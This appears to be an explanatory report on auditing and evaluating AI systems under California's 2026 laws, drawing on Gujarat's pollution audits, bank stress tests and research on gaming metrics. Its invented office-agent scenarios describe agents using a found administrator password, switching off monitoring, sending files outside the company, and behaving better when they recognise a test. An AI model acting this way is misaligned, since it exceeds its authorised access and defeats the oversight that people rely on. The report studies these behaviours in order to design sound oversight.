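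AB 1405 requires auditors, from January 2029, to register with the state before assessing whether a company's internal controls and systems meet California law. According to Mondaq, registered auditors may not have a financial or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They may not review their own earlier work. Anyone who had material responsibility at the company for the subject of the audit must wait 12 months before joining the audit. The state can investigate complaints and remove an auditor from the register.

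SB 813 adds a voluntary credential for "independent verification organisations", which must show that they know how to assess AI risks. Each must report yearly on its methods and on any funding that could affect its independence. If someone sues a company over harm from its AI model, a court may treat an audit under the law as relevant but not conclusive. This gives companies a reason to buy an audit and to prefer an auditor who is likely to approve.

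AB 1405 regulates the sale of audits, so the independence rules apparently still allow an auditor to take an ordinary fee from the company it audits. California's system resembles Gujarat's before the experiment, when factories chose and paid their auditors. Auditors there needed a state certificate and could lose it for false reports, but false readings were still widespread. The comparison is a reason for concern, although California's results may differ because AI evaluators may have stronger professional norms than Gujarat's audit firms and journalists watch them more closely.

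### The proposals of November 2026

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which moved up some of the laws' deadlines and asked for further recommendations. Its opening passages refer to AI agents that had defeated companies' security measures. The state's Government Operations Agency produced the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in consultation with its emergency office and four outside experts. The report is a proposal, and most of its recommendations would need new legislation.

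Under the proposal, the state would set basic safety standards and require companies to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Testing at all these stages would close much of the gap left by testing only before release. Evaluators would need a state licence, which the state could revoke if they lacked expertise or independence. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that evaluators would get sufficient access to the models and give state regulators their unredacted findings.

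The report also recommends that the state consider assigning evaluators to companies, according to CalMatters. Companies would apparently still pay for their audits, because another recommendation would add a surcharge to their audit fees. The surcharge would fund CalCompute, a planned public computing service, rather than a pool for evaluators.

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, reformed system | California, 2026 laws | California, November proposal |
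|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessor | Factory | Researchers, at random | Company | Possibly the state |
| Who pays | Factory | Central pool | Company | Apparently the company |
| How the assessor answers for its work | Regulator can decertify it | Others repeat 20% of readings, and pay later depends on accuracy | State can remove it from the register | State sees full findings and can revoke its licence |

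If the state assigned evaluators but companies still paid them, the pressure on evaluators would depend on how the fee was set. A fee that the state fixes in advance gives a company little influence. If the company and evaluator negotiate it each time, the company can delay or offer less to an evaluator it dislikes. If the state saw the full findings, a company could not hide a bad result. The findings would not show whether the evaluator had measured correctly, but repeating a sample of the tests would.

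### Objections to licensed evaluators

A practical objection is that there may be too few qualified evaluators. In their guidelines, Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and his colleagues call for a wide range of expertise, from cybersecurity to mental health. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms were active in the first year of the experiment, and more wanted to join the reformed system than it needed. But if only two organisations can test a model for dangerous biological knowledge, random assignment between them changes little. Brundage and colleagues suggest that smaller groups could combine their skills for one audit. Better pay could also attract more people, but training them takes time. A law that requires audits before there are enough evaluators would encourage superficial audits.

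The shortage of clients also makes AI evaluators more dependent on each one. An audit team in Gujarat could take up to 15 factories a year, so it could keep working if it lost one. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, so an evaluator that loses one of them loses a large share of its possible clients.

Developers have a legitimate worry about security, because each outsider with access to a model's weights or design gives thieves another way to steal them. Brundage and colleagues propose that a few auditors inspect the most sensitive material on the company's premises, under strict confidentiality agreements. If some information is too sensitive to share even with these auditors, an AI system could summarize it for them. This protects secrets, but if the developer supplies and controls that system, the auditors have to trust the company again.

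Governor Newsom's order also asked officials to study whether evaluators should work permanently inside AI companies. Embedded evaluators would see more than visitors do, and see it earlier. They would also spend every day with the people whose work they judge, which is the situation Bazerman and colleagues warned about. Gujarat's three-year limit on auditing one factory partly guarded against this. Regularly rotating embedded evaluators could help in the same way, but would lose some of the knowledge that makes embedding useful.

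Licensing could also let a small profession protect itself. Existing evaluators might help write entry rules that suit their own methods and keep out critics. The state might hesitate to revoke a licence if nobody else could do the work. Some of the people who shape these policies have an interest in the outcome. The group Fathom sponsored SB 813, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, and a Fathom employee co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*. Employees of METR and Apollo Research, which could gain work from mandatory audits, also co-wrote it. But they are among the people who know most about evaluation, so excluding them would make the rules worse.

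Brundage and colleagues suggest an independent body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one the United States created in 2002 for auditors of public companies. That reform introduced inspections and fines but left companies paying their own auditors. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but lawmakers did not adopt the idea. Overseeing auditors is a separate reform from changing who pays them, and is usually easier to pass.

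Finally, auditors may check paperwork instead of models. O'Shaughnessy warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law, while Bauer-Kahan expects strong legal requirements to prevent tests done for show. Both could be right, depending on what the law requires. AB 1405 covers audits of internal controls and systems, and each report must state whether the company followed its own safety standards, which a company could do fully even if those standards were weak.

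Documents still matter, because testing a model can't show whether the company protects it from theft or lets staff use riskier versions internally. But reviewing them can miss a false measurement. Gujarat's auditors had always filed reports in a standard format that described the factory's equipment and advised on reducing pollution. The reports became more reliable under a system in which someone else went back to the factory and measured again.

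## Designing AI evaluations so that passing lowers the risk

Even an honest, independent assessor can run a test that companies pass without making anything safer. A regulator should design the test so that the cheapest way to pass is to reduce the risk. Suppose a developer can fix a fault in its model for $5 million, or train the model on the likely test questions for $1 million. Either would get the model through the test, so the developer can save $4 million by training on the questions. If the regulator writes new questions each time, and training for all the possible ones would cost $8 million, the developer saves $3 million by fixing the fault.

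### Causes of safety and signs of safety

An evaluation can measure something that accompanies safety without causing it, like the tidy factory floors in the earlier example. An AI agent's frequent requests for permission might be one such sign. Limiting which passwords an agent can use lowers the risk directly, because the agent can't easily enter a system without its password.

*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) defines this distinction. In its example, a software company prefers job applicants who have contributed to open-source projects, so applicants contribute more. If contributing teaches people to program, the company gets better engineers, but if good engineers merely tend to contribute more, applicants look better without becoming more skilled.

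The improvement a rule produces is people's average true quality after they respond to it, minus their average before. Miller and colleagues count a rule as encouraging improvement if this number is above zero, and as encouraging gaming otherwise. Because the number is an average, a rule can count as encouraging improvement even when most people game it.

Rewarding a mere sign of safety can still help if companies find it cheaper to improve the sign and the real cause together. Let *x* be the change in a company's work on a real cause of safety, and *z* the change in a sign that inspectors measure. The law pays the company *z*, and the changes cost it

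0.625*x*² + 0.5*z*² − 0.5*xz*.

The last term lowers the cost of raising *x* and *z* together, perhaps because the same software restricts the agent and produces the records that inspectors check. The company does best with *x* = 0.5 and *z* = 1.25, so real safety improves even though the law rewards only the sign. If both jobs needed the same few engineers, the last term might be +0.5*xz*, and the company would choose *x* = −0.5, cutting its safety work. Miller and colleagues generalize this example and trace the idea to Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model.

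"Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise" proves that anyone with a reliable method for designing rules that encourage improvement could use it to work out which features cause which, so correlations in past data are not enough to choose a good measure. AI evaluators can run experiments that school inspectors can't, such as copying an agent, changing one safeguard in half of the copies and checking whether those copies break fewer rules than the others.

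### Combining tests to reward real work

Two tests can encourage real work together even if each would encourage cheating on its own. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, use the example of a pupil whose grade depends on an exam and homework. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each, or 4 in total, while an hour spent cheating on the exam or copying homework answers adds 3 points to that score alone.

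If only the exam counts, cheating earns more points an hour than studying. If both scores count equally, studying earns 4 points an hour, while cheating and copying earn 3 each. But if studying added only 1 point an hour to each score, it would earn 2 points an hour, and no weighting of the two scores would make it the best choice.

In general, a rule can't encourage honest work if another approach takes less effort and does at least as well on every score. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if no such approach exists, a simple weighted sum of the scores is enough to encourage honest work.

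Evaluators could test both whether an AI agent obeys its limits and whether it finishes useful jobs. A developer could pass a test of obedience alone by making the agent refuse most requests, while a test of useful work alone would encourage the developer to give the agent wide access. Using both tests favours an agent that can tell which actions its user has allowed.

The model assumes that people always want a higher score and that the evaluator knows how each activity changes it. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) instead considers people who only want a good chance of passing and may not fully understand the rule. This is closer to the situation of a company facing a legal pass mark.

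### Scoring different versions of the same harm

A company may be able to lower its harm score by replacing one form of a harm with another that the scoring method misses. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) studies this for social media platforms, where British and EU rules increasingly rely on measures of harmful content. A platform could recommend the same hateful message with different wording or a different caption, and a classifier might rate the new version much less harmful.

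Their remedy is to group versions with the same meaning and give each one the highest harm score in its group, so that swapping one version for another can't change the platform's result. They tested this on an invented catalogue of four harmless items and three harmful ones, with two versions of each harmful item. One harmful item scored 0.95 in its original form and 0.15 when altered. The platform chose the most profitable mix of recommendations that kept its average harm score within a limit.

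| Limit on the average score | Harmful share if each version keeps its own score | Harmful share if versions share the highest score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.15 | 100% | 1.2% |
| 0.20 | 100% | 7.4% |

With separate scores, the platform could recommend nothing but harmful content and still pass. Shared scores guarantee that, whatever the platform does, the harmful share can't exceed the platform's average score divided by the lowest group score among the harmful items. Here, that is 0.20 ÷ 0.85, or about 24%. At this limit, the platform's value from its recommendations was 18% lower than with separate scores.

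The guarantee depends on the auditor grouping and labelling the versions correctly. Otherwise, a platform could concentrate on the few versions the auditor mistook for harmless. The guarantee also becomes useless if the classifier misses every version of some harm. For example, if the highest score in one harmful group is 0.05, the formula gives a limit of 400%. The results come from proofs and invented catalogues, so they don't show how well auditors could group real posts.

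AI evaluators could group actions in the same way. An agent that must not delete another team's files might delete them directly, write a program that does it or ask another agent to do it. A test that penalises only the direct command would encourage developers to train against that command alone.

### When to keep the test secret

A company can't prepare narrowly for a test if it doesn't know what the test will contain, but secrecy may lead it to ignore the test. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, explains the choice between secret and announced tests by comparing them with police checks on speeding drivers. Suppose a driver gains $20 from speeding on each of ten roads, and the fine is $100. If the police can watch only one road and don't reveal which, the expected fine is $10 per road, so the driver speeds on all ten. If they announce which road they are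 watching, he at least slows down there.

With enough police to watch three of the ten roads, the expected fine rises to $30, and the driver slows down on all ten if he doesn't know which are watched, but only on those three if the police announce them. These numbers are invented. Lazear concludes that teachers should announce exactly what a test requires when pupils find learning difficult.

An AI regulator with few tests and small fines might therefore do better to announce the most dangerous abilities and test those. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation may be too small to make a large developer prepare for every possible test. A regulator that can block a release has a much stronger threat, so keeping its choice of tests secret would work better for it.

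In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026) examine secrecy for AI benchmarks. They assume that an evaluator knows only some of the tasks that matter to society, and that a developer trains its model to get the highest expected score. They prove that a fixed, published set of tasks can't guarantee the best model for society if it leaves out any task that matters. Their proof constructs a case in which the missing task is very important and calls for a different model, so it doesn't show that every published test fails badly.

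They then consider an evaluator that picks one task at random from its private collection after the developer has finished its model. The developer does best to train for every task it thinks the evaluator might pick. Truong and colleagues prove that society's loss, compared with the best possible model, is at most

4 × *B* × *D*.

*B* is the largest difference in score that any two models can have on one task. *D* measures how far the developer's beliefs about the test are from the true importance of the tasks, from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. If 100 tasks matter equally and the developer expects the evaluator to choose evenly among only 90 of them, *D* is 0.1 and the loss is at most 0.4*B*. The loss can never exceed *B*, so the guarantee is useful only if *D* is below 0.25.

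The evaluator can't actually pick a task it doesn't know. Random selection encourages work on such a task only if the developer thinks the evaluator might have it, and the developer learns more about the collection each time it sees a test. After the evaluator has revealed *m* tasks in a world with *N* possible tasks, the guarantee weakens to

4 × *B* × *m* ÷ (*m* + *N*).

With 1,000 possible tasks and 50 revealed in each round, it weakens as follows.

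| Round | Tasks revealed so far | Largest possible loss under the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.19*B* |
| 3 | 150 | 0.52*B* |
| 6 | 300 | 0.92*B* |
| 7 | 350 | 1.04*B* |

From the seventh round on, the guarantee gives no information, because the loss could never exceed *B* anyway. The developer may not have learned to exploit the test by then, but the guarantee no longer limits how much it could gain. The formula also assumes that the developer initially knows every task and its importance. If the developer knows less, the loss could be larger from the start.

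Revealing only 5 tasks a round would keep the guarantee useful until round 66, but each result would depend more on luck. If a model's scores on different tasks have a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of its average is about 0.04 with 50 tasks and 0.13 with 5.

An evaluator can counter the leakage by adding tasks where incident reports or reviews show gaps. Truong and colleagues simulated this with 400 tasks from a benchmark of general knowledge and reasoning. At first, the evaluator knew only tasks that needed four of eight skills. Without corrections, the loss kept growing over 200 rounds. When the evaluator shifted 10 or 20% of its test towards the gaps each round, the loss rose at first and then shrank. The simulated developer behaved as the theory assumes, so the result checks the theory's logic but doesn't show how companies would respond. Adding tasks can also be slow: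 HELM, a well-known collection of AI benchmarks, added only about 20 over five years.

### The dispute over publishing bank stress tests

Secret tests have their own problems, and American banks have complained about them for years. The Federal Reserve regularly estimates how much banks with at least $100 billion in assets would lose in a hypothetical severe recession, and the results help determine how much capital each bank must hold. The banks did not know the full details of the models behind the estimates, and a 2024 lawsuit alleged that these opaque models made the results volatile, according to Hintze (2026).

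In October 2025, the Federal Reserve (2025) asked the public to comment on its supervisory stress test models, its method for designing recession scenarios and the scenarios for 2026. The published documents would generally include each model's equations, variables, coefficients and limitations, according to a Federal Reserve memo. The board voted 6–1 to seek comments (GRIP, *Fed votes to publish supervisory stress test models*).

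Michelle Bowman, the board member in charge of bank supervision, argued that the tests had lacked transparency and a meaningful way to appeal. Volkova's *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models*, in American Banker, quotes another governor, Stephan Miran, who expects disclosure and public comment to test the models more rigorously. The article also reports critics' fears that banks could use their knowledge of the models to "game the result" and hold less capital.

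Both arguments are plausible. A bank can't effectively challenge an error in an equation it has never seen. But if a published model underestimates the losses on one kind of loan, every large bank has a reason to make more of those loans. The banks would then all be vulnerable to the same mistake, which could make the financial system riskier even if each bank passed its test.

The change is only partly complete. The Federal Reserve released the model details for comment in October 2025, according to its *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability Proposals Q&As* (2025), so it can't make those versions secret again. Its *Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2026) gives February 21, 2026, as the extended deadline for comments. FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests* reports that the board kept existing capital requirements through 2027, when it may calculate new ones with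 models that reflect the comments. The effect of publication on the banks' capital was therefore unknown in early 2026.

An AI regulator can publish the harms it tests for, the scoring rules, the pass mark and some practice questions, and keep the current questions private until it retires them. Developers would then know what the law expects, and outsiders could look for mistakes in old tests. But Kleinberg and Raghavan warn that secrets tend to leak through the evaluator's decisions and that insiders gain an advantage. For example, a company that hires a former evaluator might learn which questions are coming.

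### Testing whether an AI agent stays within its scope

An invented example shows how the different safeguards could work together. Suppose a law allows a company to sell an AI agent for office work only if the agent stays within its authorised scope, meaning it does only what its user and the user's employer have allowed.

The evaluator starts with a threat model, a list of the ways the agent could do harm. An agent tidying a project folder, for example, might read private staff records, use an administrator's password it finds in an old email, switch off monitoring software or send files outside the company. The evaluator then builds scenarios in which breaking a rule would make the job easier. In one, the agent needs a locked file and can find the administrator's password in the mailbox. The right response is to ask for access or report that it can't finish.

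The agent fails a scenario if it commits a serious breach by any route on the evaluator's list. It also has to finish most of the jobs that are possible within its limits, so a developer can't pass by making it refuse everything.

The evaluator publishes 300 practice scenarios and writes 300 equally hard ones that the developer never sees. A higher score on the published scenarios than on the hidden ones shows score inflation.

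| Share of scenarios with a serious breach | Earlier version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Published scenarios | 8% | 1% |
| Held-out scenarios | 8% | 6% |

Breaches fell by 7 percentage points on the published scenarios but by only 2 on the held-out ones, so the published scenarios overstate the improvement by 5 points. With 300 scenarios in each set, the 95% margin of error for the final 5-point gap between the sets is about 3 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The earlier version had equal results on both sets before anyone had trained on the published scenarios, which suggests that the two sets are about equally hard.

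The comparison would miss an agent that recognises both sets as tests and behaves better in both. To make this less likely, the evaluator can build scenarios from real job records, with the names removed, and check whether the agent can tell them apart from ordinary work. If it identifies the tests much more often than chance, the evaluator should rewrite them before relying on the results. Passing this check is weaker evidence than failing it, since a model can recognise a test without revealing it.

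The evaluator also has to test the product that customers will get. A developer could submit an agent that can read only one folder and then sell it with access to a customer's entire network. The test should use the same tools, memory, permissions and reasoning settings as the product, and the developer should have to repeat it after major changes. Testing the whole product also gives the developer credit for strict access controls, which may be the cheapest way to pass and reduce the risk as long as customers get them too.

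### What a perfect result shows

Suppose a later version commits no serious breach in 300 held-out scenarios. If the trials are independent and its true breach rate is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *p* is 1%. The evaluator can therefore be 95% confident only that the breach rate is below about 1%.

If customers give the agent ten million similar jobs, a rate of 1% would mean 100,000 serious breaches. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the evaluator would need about three million independent trials without a breach.

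The evaluator may also learn less from 300 trials than the number suggests. If the scenarios are slight variations on 30 basic situations, and the agent always behaves the same way in each situation, there are only 30 independent trials, and the upper limit on the breach rate is about 9.5%. Adding more trials also can't reveal a danger that the threat model leaves out.

As on Chatbot Arena, repeated attempts make a lucky result more likely. If a developer submits ten versions, each with a true breach rate of 1% and each tested on 300 new scenarios, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The regulator should therefore limit retests or count all the results together.

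Difficult scenarios make a limited number of trials more informative. Suppose only one in every 1,000 real jobs contains a strong temptation to break a rule, but all 300 test scenarios do. Ten million real jobs would then include about 10,000 tempting ones. If the agent breaks the rules in at most 1% of those and never in ordinary jobs, it commits at most 100 serious breaches. The evaluator would have to check against real use both how often temptations occur and whether the agent always follows the rules in ordinary jobs. If temptations were ten times as common, the limit would rise to 1,000 breaches.

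### Comparing the test with real use

After release, reviewers can check a random sample of job records against the test result. If the agent's true breach rate is 1% or less, they should find no more than about 1,000 serious breaches in 100,000 records. If they find 2,000, the test has underestimated the risk, and the evaluator can use the missed situations to write new scenarios. Incident reports from customers can also reveal new dangers, but they are a poor measure of the breach rate because the number of incidents a company finds depends on how hard it looks.

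A company that knows when auditors will check its records can choose to behave well only at those times. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a company that reports a compliance figure in each of 12 periods. When the company cheats, it usually overstates the figure by about 5 percentage points. The auditor checks some periods and objects only if the gap between the reported and true figures is too large to be due to chance.

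| Company's behaviour | Auditor's checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exaggerates every time | Every third period | Caught at the first check |
| Exaggerates only between checks | Four random dates, announced in advance | Never caught |
| Exaggerates every time | Four random dates, kept secret | Caught in all 30 runs |
| Exaggerates and bases its report on 100 cases instead of 1,000 | Every third period | Never caught |
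| Exaggerates and bases its report on 100 cases instead of 1,000 | Every third period, with at least 500 cases required | Caught at the first check |

Random dates did not help when the auditor announced them in advance. The number of cases also matters because small samples vary more. When the reported figure is 50%, the auditor objects to gaps above 3.1 points with 1,000 cases, but only to gaps above 9.8 points with 100. Requiring at least 500 cases prevents companies from exploiting this, although it would also catch honest companies that have fewer cases.

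Frequent checks also produce false alarms. An honest company with ordinary random errors had about a 5% chance of a false alarm at each check, or nearly 20% over four checks. A stricter standard of proof kept the total to 6.5% or less, but the auditor then took longer to catch a company whose exaggeration varied.

The simulation shows how particular tricks get past particular audit rules, but not how often real companies use them, because Burnat and Davidson did not fit it to company data or model what a company gains from cheating. The simulated companies that didn't know the dates used simple strategies, and a real company might find a better one.

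### Declared assumptions and safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The company might argue that because the office agent committed no serious breach in 300 trials, it will rarely commit one at work. That conclusion depends on several assumptions that the test result does not establish.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose that the law should require developers to publish such assumptions and justify them. Independent experts would review the justifications, and the developer would have to stop development if they were inadequate. Developers could withhold details that would help attackers. Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, identify three main assumptions behind tests of an existing model's dangerous abilities:

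- The evaluators have considered every important way the model could do harm.
- A model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the real dangerous task.
- The evaluators have brought out the model's full abilities.

The scope test also depends on the agent behaving the same way at work as in the test. Predicting the dangers of future models requires further assumptions. Developers often plan to stop when a model shows early warning signs, which works only if those signs appear long enough before the dangerous ability does. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can currently justify assuming they will.

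A list of assumptions makes it harder for a company to claim more than its test shows. It also helps investigators learn from an incident. If the office agent leaks staff records in a way that no scenario covered, investigators know the threat model was incomplete.

The rule on stopping development is harder to apply. Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to adequately justify their assumptions about misuse by people, but they see no clear way to justify key assumptions about AI systems that act on their own. If reviewers strictly required adequate justification, the rule could stop development of many agents regardless of their test results. Lawmakers who want this could prohibit such development openly. If reviewers were lenient, companies could pass by writing persuasive documents.

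A regulator could make the documents harder to game by requiring a prediction with each assumption. If the company claimed that its scenarios represent ordinary office work, it might predict serious breaches in no more than 1% of job records in the first month. If reviewers found breaches in 2%, the company would have to withdraw the claim and limit the agent's access until it had found the cause. This would not help with a rare catastrophe, because the prediction might not fail until the disaster happened. For those dangers, the regulator would still have to judge the argument before release.

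### What each safeguard blocks and costs

Some of these safeguards have evidence from other fields, but others have only mathematical models or arguments behind them.

| Safeguard | Response it blocks | Main cost | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing useful work as well as obedience | Passing by refusing most jobs | More trials | A mathematical model |
| Scoring every version by its group's worst | Switching to a version that the scorer misses | Grouping mistakes can penalise harmless behaviour | Proofs and invented examples |
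| Fresh held-out scenarios | Training on known questions | New scenarios for each round | A test that pupils hadn't prepared for exposed inflated scores in an American school district |
| Realistic tests of the product as sold | Behaving well only in tests, or submitting a safer version | Access to private job records, and new tests after changes | Diesel cars approved under Europe's road test were cleaner |
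| Secret audit dates | Cheating between checks | Auditors must be ready at any time | Simulation, and unannounced repeat readings in Gujarat as part of a larger reform |
| Random checks of job records after release | Hiding behind a good test result | Customers' privacy and reviewers' time | Measurements on the road exposed Volkswagen's cheating |
| Declared assumptions | Claiming more than the test shows | Expert review and possible delays | Arguments, but no trial |

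The safeguards can also undermine each other. Publishing old scenarios helps outsiders find mistakes but gives developers more material to train on. If each new scenario costs $2,000 to write and check, replacing 300 of them costs $600,000 per round, so a regulator with a small budget may keep using old ones for too long. Heavy penalties for breaches found after release could encourage a company to keep poor records. To avoid this, the regulator can set the record-keeping rules itself, choose which records to check, and punish missing records more severely than breaches the company reports.
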